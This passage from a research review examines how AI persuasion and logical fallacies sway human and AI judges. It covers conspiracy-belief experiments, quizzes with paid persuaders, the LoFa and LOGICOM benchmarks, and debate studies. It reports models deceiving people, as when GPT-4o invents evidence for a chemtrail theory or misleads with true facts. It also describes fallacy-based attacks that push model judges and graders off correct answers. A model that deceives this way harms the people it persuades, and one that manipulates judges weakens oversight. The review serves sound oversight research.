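| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

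When models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in the theory by about the same amount, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

Arguing for the truth was more effective on some other measures. In the first study, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. In the last study, participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the chat. Arguments against the theories made people much less willing to share posts supporting them, while arguments for the theories had little effect on sharing, even when they changed private beliefs.

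Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the average rise in belief in the theories it promoted from 11.9 points to 4.6, a drop of almost two thirds. In about 15 percent of the conversations with this instruction, it didn't really argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The remaining conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average. Refusals therefore explain a little under half of the drop, and weaker persuasion explains the rest.

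A rise of 7.8 points is still substantial for a model whose claims were mostly accurate. Even without the accuracy instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims in favor of the theories were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side.

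### A quiz with paid persuaders

Conspiracy theories are a special case, because many people are already suspicious of official accounts. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues instead used trivia questions, questions designed to invite a common mistake, and forecasts of future events. Some of the 888 quiz takers answered alone. The rest had a chat partner and were told only that it might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. The table shows how often the quiz takers chose the correct answer.

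| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers working alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar pattern. Compared with people answering the same quiz alone, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher when the model argued for right answers and 17.5 points lower when it argued for wrong ones.

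Wrong answers had more room to spread than right ones, so these figures don't show that lying works better than telling the truth. About 30 percent of answers would have been wrong without help, and Claude's arguments for the right answer corrected roughly 41 percent of those. About 70 percent would have been right, and its arguments for the wrong answer made roughly 22 percent of those wrong. By this measure, arguments for the right answer were almost twice as effective. That may simply be because people who know an answer are harder to persuade than people who are guessing.

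The set-up is close to consultancy, with half the assigned answers wrong. The two columns average to about 69 percent accuracy with Claude, slightly below the 70 percent people achieved alone, so very persuasive advice that was wrong half the time did not help overall. However, unlike a consultancy judge, the quiz takers had no hidden text to ask about, so they had less to gain from listening.

Quiz takers did become warier of Claude. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers showed no clear decline. Agreement also dropped from 73 to 61 percent after a quiz taker saw Claude argue against an answer they were very sure of, but it did not drop this way with human persuaders. Defending obvious falsehoods may therefore make an arguer less persuasive to the same judge later.

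Liu and colleagues also examined why Claude was persuasive. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and more often used words of total certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely." In their statistical model, these words of certainty accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead in compliance.

### Champion debaters against AI

These were fairly old models arguing against ordinary people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruiting some of the best human persuaders they could find. The researchers came mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

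In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with someone arguing for it, then rated their agreement again. The table shows the average rise in agreement, compared with people who had a neutral chat about something else.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
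| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another eight hours of coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

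The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 combinations of persuader and study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75).

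People were almost unable to detect false claims. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly they felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. These are correlations, and the policies had no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't directly measure persuasion toward a falsehood. But it gives little reason to expect that people would resist such persuasion.

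Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that confident wording explained the AI's lead. Their models used fewer words expressing total certainty than people did, and adjusting for such words did not reduce the lead. Word choice may have mattered in the quiz because the messages were so short, or some other feature of Claude's writing may have produced the earlier result.

### Do the effects last outside the laboratory?

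When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, most of the effect had gone. Among people who had talked about policy five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A separate experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, people received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

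In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) argues that laboratory studies skip the hardest parts of persuasion. Researchers pay participants to have the conversation, while a campaign has to win people's attention first. Simon adds that established views are harder to shift. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure, so their results don't show how firm believers or skeptics would respond. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

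Simon's doubts are good reasons not to predict election results from these experiments, but they apply much less to AI oversight. A judge is already paying attention, because the job is to read the arguments, and the judge often has no firm view on the question. Even if the effect fades after ten months, the judge will have given a verdict long before then.

### Did fallacies do the persuading?

None of the three belief-change experiments shows that fallacies changed people's minds, because none counted fallacies. A model that persuades someone of a falsehood may have used a straw man, but it may also have invented evidence, selected true facts misleadingly, or produced more material than anyone could check.

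In one conversation that Costello and colleagues reproduce, a participant was initially 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. This increase would have been reasonable if the evidence had been real. The participant's mistake was to trust the source, and knowing the names of fallacies would not have prevented it.

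Other large experiments also suggest that models persuade mainly through information. Rand, Summerfield and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better prompts raised it by up to 27 percent. The researchers concluded that both methods worked by exploiting the models' ability to find and use information quickly. But the same facts can support a careful argument or a string of hasty generalizations, so counting claims doesn't show whether an argument is fallacious.

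The accuracy instruction doesn't settle the question either. GPT-4o was told to aim for "factual veracity/logical accuracy" as well as persuasion, so it may have used fewer fallacies as well as fewer false claims. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the claims, so we can't tell how much of the drop in persuasion came from better reasoning.

Fallacies are most likely to have mattered in the conversations where nearly all the claims were true. If true claims lead someone to a false belief, the claims can't have proved it. Sometimes the inference is a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization from one real government cover-up to another that never happened. In other cases the listener reasons sensibly from the facts given but can't know what the model left out. A few false claims among many true ones could also have caused most of the persuasion.

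Researchers could separate these explanations by writing four versions of the same case, each pairing either good or fallacious arguments with either real or invented evidence. The versions would need the same length, tone and number of claims. If belief changes varied as much as in the first conspiracy study, detecting a 3-point difference between two versions would take roughly 500 people per version. That is well within the size of existing experiments, but nobody seems to have run this one.

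### Can people learn to resist?

If fallacies do persuade people, teaching people to recognize them might help. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built an AI tutor to do this. The student defends a fallacious statement from a US presidential debate, and the tutor tries to get them to see what is wrong with it.

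At each turn, the tutor divides the student's argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects the two. Suppose the student claims that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in a scandal. The scandal is the evidence, and the assumption is that a friend's behavior reveals the candidate's character. The tutor asks for evidence if there is none, and asks about the assumption if it is missing or unclear. It offers a counterargument only once the argument is complete. A second check makes sure that the reply follows the chosen strategy.

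This structure helped the tutor keep to its position. In simulated lessons, the new tutor did so from start to finish in 88 percent of conversations, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary GPT-4o tutor. Twenty people then talked to both tutors and rated the new one more helpful for understanding fallacies, at 4.15 out of 5 against 3.35.

The ratings show that people liked the lessons, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether participants could then spot fallacies in new arguments or had become harder to mislead. Brief instruction isn't a complete defense. In the experiment on author labels, all the participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, and those who thought a person had written the comments still rated the fallacious ones above the middle of the scale. The experiment had no comparison group without the introduction, so it can't show whether the introduction helped.

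A good test of teaching people to spot fallacies would need to include sound arguments as well as fallacious ones, because people who have just learned that appeals to authority can be fallacious might start to reject competent experts, a mistake automated detectors also make. The test would also need to measure beliefs, since a student could get very good at naming straw men and still be just as easy to convince with an invented survey.

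## Do fallacious arguments persuade AI judges?

Debate experiments often use a language model as the judge because it can read thousands of arguments much more cheaply than people can. Developers also use models to grade other models' answers during training, so an argument that misleads the grader can affect what the next model learns. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly talked models out of correct answers with arguments full of obvious fallacies. But many of those arguments also contained invented evidence, so it is unclear how much the fallacies contributed.

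### An early test without right answers

In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh and colleagues introduced LOGICOM, a test in which one model tries to convince another of a claim. They took two opposing claims from each of 100 *New York Times* debate topics, such as that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal. GPT-3.5 was always the persuader, and the listener was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The two models talked for up to ten rounds, and then a third model, Google's PaLM, decided whether the listener had agreed.

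In one version, the persuader argued for the claim. In another, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies. The fallacies raised the share of claims that GPT-3.5 accepted from 29 to 37 percent, and the share that GPT-4 accepted from 37 to 67 percent. According to the paper's abstract, fallacies convinced the two models 41 and 69 percent more often, but the averages above give relative increases of about 28 and 81 percent.

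These topics have no agreed answers, so a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. But the claims come in opposing pairs, and accepting both claims in a pair suggests bad judgment. GPT-4 accepted about 134 of the 200 claims in an average run with fallacies, so it must have agreed with both sides on at least 34 of the 100 topics. With ordinary arguments it accepted about 74, few enough that it need not have agreed with both sides of any topic.

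To check whether any rewriting would have helped the persuader, Payandeh and colleagues also used a second helper that made the messages fair and persuasive. On 28 percent of claims, the fallacious helper convinced GPT-4 and the fair one did not. The reverse happened on fewer than 1 percent. For GPT-3.5, the figures were much closer, at about 18 and 11 percent.

The comparison still does not isolate the quality of the reasoning. The fallacious helper could also use false information. The ordinary arguments may have contained fallacies too, because the persuader was instructed to be persuasive but was not instructed to avoid fallacies. PaLM also sometimes misreported the listener's position.

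### Questions with known answers

Shen and colleagues used factual questions so they could tell when a persuader had moved a model from a right answer to a wrong one. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 questions and ten types of fallacy. For nearly every combination of question and fallacy, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a series of three arguments for a wrong answer. The same model then checked that the arguments contained the intended fallacy. In a trial, its checks agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95 percent of the time.

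The test has three steps:

1. **Baseline.** The model answers the question by choosing from a list of options. If it is wrong, the test ends.
2. **Bare claim.** The persuader asserts the wrong answer without any argument, for example, "I believe Brazil is going to host the 2022 World Cup." If the model accepts this, the test ends.
3. **Fallacies.** The persuader presents up to three arguments of the same type, and the researchers repeat the question after each one. The test ends if the model chooses the wrong answer.

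The resistance score, LFR@3, is the share of questions on which the model holds out through all three arguments, counting only questions where it passed the first two steps:

LFR@3 = questions where the model never switched to a wrong answer / questions where it passed steps 1 and 2

Suppose a model answers 400 questions correctly, keeps 350 of those answers when shown a false claim with no argument, and keeps 280 of those 350 when shown an argument. Its score is 280/350, or 80 percent. The score leaves out the 50 answers it gave up without any argument, so the screening makes gullible models look better than they are.

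The test also counts a model as having resisted if it switches to "don't know". In one conversation, GPT-3.5 began with the correct answer that evidence does not support learning styles, the theory that people learn faster when lessons suit their preferred sense. It switched to "don't know" after the first argument, kept that answer after the second, and chose a wrong answer after the third. If the persuader had stopped after two arguments, the test would have counted GPT-3.5 as having resisted, even though it had abandoned the right answer.

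### Which fallacies worked?

The table shows each model's resistance in percent, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of questions. The three Llama 3.1 models range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

| Fallacy | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 26 | 20 | 29 | 80 | 87 |
| Straw man | 44 | 45 | 57 | 78 | 85 |
| Appeal to authority | 59 | 72 | 80 | 67 | 80 |
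| False dilemma | 57 | 69 | 74 | 84 | 91 |
| Hasty generalization | 66 | 79 | 85 | 88 | 94 |
| False cause | 68 | 78 | 86 | 89 | 93 |
| Red herring | 69 | 82 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| Slippery slope | 75 | 87 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| Circular reasoning | 77 | 83 | 93 | 89 | 93 |
| Ad hominem | 78 | 87 | 90 | 86 | 89 |
| All ten | 62 | 70 | 77 | 84 | 89 |

The Llama models were most vulnerable to equivocation and straw man arguments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were most vulnerable to appeals to authority, which GPT-3.5 resisted only 40 percent of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to fallacies that distract or distort than to those with faulty reasoning or evidence. But they count red herring and ad hominem as distractions, and the larger models resisted both well, so the pattern comes from only three of the five fallacies that distract or distort.

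Larger Llama models resisted better overall, with average resistance rising from 62 percent for the smallest to 77 percent for the largest. (The paper gives 59.75 percent for the smallest, apparently because of an error in its red herring average.) But size hardly helped against equivocation. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one, and the largest still gave up the right answer about 70 percent of the time.

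In one equivocation conversation, the persuader told Llama 70B that Brazil was the true host of the 2022 World Cup because its fans and players gave the tournament its soul. The model first replied that "host" means the country that organizes the event. Two arguments later, it conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense." It then chose Brazil over Qatar from the list, answering the original question as if the new meaning of "host" applied.

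Some of the differences between fallacies may come from how DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. One of its circular arguments about the Earth's crust includes the line "Circular? Yes—but that's what makes it irrefutable." Stating the flaw presumably makes an argument easier to reject, although one of the World Cup arguments was also labeled an equivocation in its own text and still contributed to Llama's change of position. Other passages are absurd, such as a red herring about alien civilizations. A good score on LoFa therefore doesn't show that a model would resist a subtle fallacy.

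The scores also depend on the source of the attacks. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the arguments for two of the question sets, the three models they retested were 3 to 12 points more resistant. They queried the commercial models between May and July 2025, and all the models in the table are now old. Newer models may be better both at resisting attacks and at writing them.

### The fallacy or the invented evidence?

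Shen and colleagues argue that the bare-claim step lets them more confidently attribute later changes to the fallacious reasoning. But the arguments in the third step also include the forged facts described earlier.

The appeals to authority show the problem most clearly. GPT-4 first answered, correctly, that the first train in America ran in 1830. It changed its answer after an argument cited a white paper from a "National Transportation Heritage Foundation," endorsed by a department at Harvard, and a Smithsonian historian's testimony to Congress. All of this was invented. Like the participant who believed fabricated evidence about chemical spraying, GPT-4 erred by relying on the source.

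Repetition is another possible cause. Each model received the false claim once on its own and then up to three more times at the end of an argument. Model judges can also be inconsistent without any persuasion. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare pairs of answers and found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. LoFa's factual questions are probably less prone to this, but without a comparison we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway.

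The experiment proposed earlier for human listeners, which pairs good or fallacious arguments with real or invented evidence, would also work for models. If good arguments from invented facts made models give up the right answer as often as fallacious arguments from the same facts did, the fallacies would not have made the persuasion more effective. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers would need another condition in which the persuader only repeats its claim three more times, without arguing for it.

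LoFa gives some reason to think that the fallacious reasoning itself persuades judges, because some fallacies need little or no false evidence. The World Cup argument about fans and soul, for example, depends mostly on changing the meaning of "host." Fake facts therefore explain the Llama models' weakness against equivocation less well than they explain GPT-4's weakness against appeals to authority.

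### Truth against a forceful falsehood

The listeners in LOGICOM and LoFa hear only one side. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) gave a judge two answers to the same question. One explained the truth neutrally, and the other defended a falsehood forcefully and emotionally. There were no rebuttals. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. The study tested five small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each model wrote both answers and judged them.

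They defined the persuasion override rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. A second measure gives more weight to confident mistakes:

confidence-weighted rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge gives three right verdicts with confidence 0.5 and one wrong verdict with confidence 0.9, its unweighted error rate is 25 percent, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 0.9/2.4, or about 38 percent. Agarwal and Khanna calculated confidence by multiplying the judge's own rating by the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

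All five models sometimes chose the falsehood confidently. The weighted rate was generally lowest when the limit was 90 to 120 words per answer. For some models it rose again with longer answers, perhaps because they left more room for rhetoric.

However, the study always wrote the false answer forcefully and the true answer neutrally. A judge that doesn't know whether sharks get cancer might choose wrongly regardless of style. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would need to swap the styles and also present both answers in the same style. The study also didn't count fallacies.

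### Do models and people find the same replies convincing?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They formed 3,016 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post but only one had changed the poster's mind. They then asked eight models to play the poster and decide whether each reply would change their view.

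The models agreed poorly with the poster. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, and the models disagreed with the poster on 41 to 46 percent of the replies. Since half of the replies had succeeded, random guessing would have produced disagreement on 50 percent.

Models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or authoritative sources, at least when a reply combined them with other appeals. Replies that used logic, emotion and credibility together convinced people 57 percent of the time and models 66 percent. Replies that used only credibility convinced both about 30 percent of the time, but they made up just 0.2 percent of the sample. Purely emotional replies convinced people 42 percent of the time and models 24 percent, though they made up only about 1 percent of the sample.

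This fits GPT-4's weakness against invented authorities in LoFa. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in model judges, also lists "authority bias" among the problems that other researchers had reported. But giving weight to a credible source isn't a fallacy, and models may sometimes be right to do it more than Reddit users do. The Reddit data show which replies persuaded the poster, not which were sound, so disagreeing with the poster doesn't make a model a worse judge.

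Confident wording seemed to matter less. Replies with more words such as "certainly" were slightly more likely to persuade people, but were not clearly associated with the models' verdicts. This is a reason to doubt that a forceful tone alone misled the judges in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, although the two studies used different models and texts.

The judge's assigned role also made a large difference. All eight models were less likely to predict that a reply would succeed when they judged the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong predictions of success fell from 38 to 9 percent of all replies, but its wrong predictions of failure rose from 8 to 38 percent, so it became harder to convince without becoming more accurate.

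### When should a judge change its mind?

A judge needs to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, but LoFa measures only whether it resists bad ones. A judge that never changed its answer would score 100 percent on LoFa, even though it would not benefit from a debate.

Suppose two judges always hear an argument against their first answer, and the argument is fallacious if the answer was right and sound if it was wrong. One judge never changes its answer. The other keeps 80 percent of its right answers and corrects 70 percent of its wrong ones. If both start out right 90 percent of the time, the stubborn judge stays at 90 percent accuracy and the open one falls to 79 percent. If both start at 60 percent, the stubborn judge stays there and the open one rises to 76 percent. With these numbers, openness improves accuracy whenever the judge starts out right less than about 78 percent of the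 time. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer well alone, so openness should matter more there than in a test of familiar facts.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge must be open to both sides' arguments but should not decide a case on the skill of the advocates. They tested language models on this using 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments as advocates, and 20 set-ups of various models acted as judges. Each judge saw the facts and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate.

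The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. They measured persuadability by how far the results departed from that:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 percent of its trials against another, the pairing scores 0.25. Judges' average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the advocate a judge favored in a pairing won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the favored advocate won 63 to 91 percent of the time. Some of this is luck, since a judge that flipped coins would still score about 0.04 with about 100 trials per pairing.

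A low score can also mean either that the judge has a firm view of the case or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties in some trials. They also had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the side it had ruled against. They presented this argument once in a fresh conversation and once after showing the judge its first verdict. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

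| Judge | Average wins of preferred advocate | Verdict changed when order was swapped | Changed after one-sided argument | Changed after one-sided argument, own verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
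| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*The last three columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn the earlier model.

Gemini and GPT-5 nano have similarly low persuasion scores in the first column. Gemini rarely changed its verdict under any condition, but GPT-5 nano was persuaded by most one-sided arguments and reversed its verdict in more than half of the trials when the order changed. GPT-5 nano's low score probably reflects near-random verdicts rather than resistance to persuasion.

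Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when it could see that it had already given one. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An argument that contradicts the model's earlier answer looks like a user's objection, while a judge who hears two opposing advocates has no single user to please. In LoFa, too, a user presses the model over several turns to abandon its answer, so LoFa may partly measure sycophancy. Its failure rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a fallacy would persuade a debate judge.

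The legal judges did respond partly to substance. In Suttle and Lillis's test, two of the advocates each argued against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though its win rate was only 51 to 68 percent.

It is harder to say whether the judges preferred better arguments overall. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The study didn't label fallacies either, so a winning argument could have been legally stronger or just more appealing to a model.

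### Do models miss fallacies or ignore them?

*Justice or Prejudice?* also lists "fallacy-oversight bias," which concerns a model judge's ability to recognize and avoid logical fallacies. But failing to recognize a fallacy is different from recognizing it and being persuaded by it anyway.

Models are often much better at noticing fallacies when asked to look for them. In the test by Singh described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B caught 98 percent of fallacious arguments when given detailed instructions for finding them. In LoFa, the same model abandoned about 38 percent of its correct answers, where the fallacies were often cruder but nobody mentioned them. The two tests used different arguments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

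Payandeh and colleagues noticed something similar in LOGICOM. GPT-3.5 wrote fallacies on request as the persuader's helper, then accepted them as the listener without identifying them. That doesn't prove GPT-3.5 could have detected the fallacies, since writing a fallacy on request is a different task from detecting one.

In other cases, the model clearly noticed the trick but treated it as a good argument. Shortly before choosing Brazil, Llama 70B called its persuader "a master of semantic pivots" and praised the redefinition of hosting as "a clever move." Shen and colleagues also traced Llama 8B's internal predictions in two conversations where it gave up the right answer. At one stage, its most likely words were "None" or "neither", before it settled on the wrong answer. They interpret this as a conflict between the model's prior knowledge and what it had just read, but two conversations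 are not much evidence.

Asking a model to think first may help. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance on one of LoFa's question sets by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies. Resistance to appeals to authority fell by about 2 points, perhaps because the model believed the invented experts and reasoned from false evidence. The prompt told GPT-4 to answer without explanation, so a judge that wrote out its reasoning might have improved more. Feng and colleagues found that having judges write their own criteria before comparing answers reduced inconsistent preferences by 16 percent.

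*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested whether models questioning lawyers in the style of US Supreme Court justices caught flaws in the lawyers' arguments. One version of the prompt told the models to nitpick logical errors. People often found the questions realistic, but the models still tended to be sycophantic. A model can therefore sound like a critical judge without challenging a weak argument very much.

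Researchers could test whether judges miss fallacies or ignore them by giving one model the same arguments in two separate conversations, asking in one whether each argument contains a fallacy and in the other for a verdict. If the model changed its answer mostly after fallacies it had failed to identify, it would need to get better at detecting them. If it often changed its answer after fallacies it could identify, reminding it to look for them while judging might be enough. As in tests of people, some of the arguments should be sound.

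## Do fallacies still sway human judges when an opponent can reply?

In debate, a judge who overlooks a false dilemma may still hear the opponent point out a third option. Most of the persuaders in the belief-change experiments described earlier had no opponent. The detective-story experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues comes closer, because two models argue before a human judge and only one uses manipulative rhetoric. The judges shifted toward the manipulative side. But the opponent never got to answer the fallacies, and the study is too small to show that fallacies alone caused the shift.

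### How the researchers built the debates

The four stories are short mysteries with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a dinner party. One model accuses Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest whose suit has large pockets. For each story, Liu and colleagues picked the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most.

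1. The researchers generated one plain debate per story. Each side speaks three times: it retells facts that favor its case, accuses its suspect, and rebuts the other accusation. A plan fixes the facts and conclusions in each speech, and neither side may invent evidence.
2. A model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four tactics: fallacies, anchoring, jargon or extra length. The other side's speeches stayed exactly the same.
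3. The researchers applied each tactic to both sides in turn and made two versions each time. Together with the plain debates, this gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 dialogues.
4. AI judges screened the dialogues for quality and checked that each tactic had some effect.
5. Each human judge read one dialogue, without the original story, and chose the side that seemed to be accusing the real culprit. A correct verdict earned 50 cents on top of the $4.50 fee. After excluding people who failed a check or read implausibly fast, the researchers had 369 judges, of whom 72 had read a plain debate.

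The tactics supported the right answer as often as the wrong one, so the study can separate their effect from the effect of being right.

The fallacious speeches drew on seven fallacies. Five appear in the table near the start, some under other names: hasty generalization, straw man, false dilemma, *post hoc ergo propter hoc* and begging the question. The other two are the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by where it came from, and moral equivalence, which treats a minor wrong as if it were serious, for example by claiming that filing evidence late is no different from destroying it.

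The researchers gave the model sample lines for each tactic. In the sample for hasty generalization, a lawyer mentions that the defendant once lost his temper with a coworker, then adds, "That single outburst tells you exactly who he is." A plain version would use the outburst only to draw a conclusion about the event in question, not about his whole character.

The instructions illustrate extra length with a plain version of an argument and a longer one. The plain version says that muddy footprints connect a man named Daniel to a garden and so support the accusation against him. The longer version repeats this, then adds that a broken latch shows someone came through the rear gate and that Daniel was seen nearby. These additions give the judge more evidence, not just more words, so a judge who moves toward the side with the longer version may be reasoning well.

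### What a shift of 8.6 points means

| Tactic | What the rewritten side did | Judges | Shift toward that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | Added a second reason with its own facts | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for everything else | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
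| Fallacies | Relied on one of the seven fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four | | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

To calculate the shift, Liu and colleagues called the first speaker Side A and the second Side B, and fitted this model to the verdicts:

log-odds of choosing Side A = α + β*X*

Here *X* is 1 if Side A used a tactic, −1 if Side B did, and 0 in a plain debate. The average shift toward the manipulative side is then

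shift = ½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The fitted values were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. They imply that 69.3 percent of judges choose Side A when it uses a tactic and 52.0 percent when Side B does. Half the difference is about 8.6 points. If the tactics had no effect, a result this strong would be very unlikely (*p* = 0.002).

The raw figures are less consistent than the model's results. In the plain debates, 70.8 percent of judges chose Side A. When Side A used a tactic, its share fell slightly, to 66.9 percent. When Side B used one, Side B's share rose from 29.2 to 50.3 percent. The 8.6 points are the average of a 3.9-point loss for the first speaker and a 21.1-point gain for the second. Manipulative rhetoric may help the second speaker more, or the 72 people who read plain debates may have happened to favor Side A. The difference between these two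 effects is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

The extra evidence in the longer speeches doesn't explain the whole result either. The other three tactics produced shifts of about 7.8 points on average.

### Why the result for fallacies is inconclusive

The estimate for fallacies is close to the pooled estimate, but only 76 judges read a debate containing fallacies. With so few judges, the data are consistent with anything from a small shift away from the fallacious side to an 18-point shift toward it, including no shift. The pooled estimate uses almost four times as many judges, so its interval is about half as wide and excludes zero.

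The four tactics have similar estimates, and Liu and colleagues tested whether their effects differed and found no sign of it (*p* = 0.96). But intervals this wide could easily hide a real difference. Fallacies might have no effect at all, while the other three tactics account for the pooled shift.

The study provides even less evidence about particular fallacies. If the researchers divided the seven fallacies evenly among the 16 fallacious dialogues, about eleven people judged each fallacy. If the true shift is 7 points, a study would need roughly 360 judges of fallacious debates to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

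All these intervals also account only for chance variation from the judges. They don't show how much the results would change with other stories, and there were only four stories.

### The opponent could not answer the fallacies

When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, they kept the other side's original speeches, including the rebuttal, so the opponent was rebutting a speech the judge never saw. Even in the plain debates, they prompted each model to answer a fixed summary of the opposing claim and ignore the opponent's actual wording.

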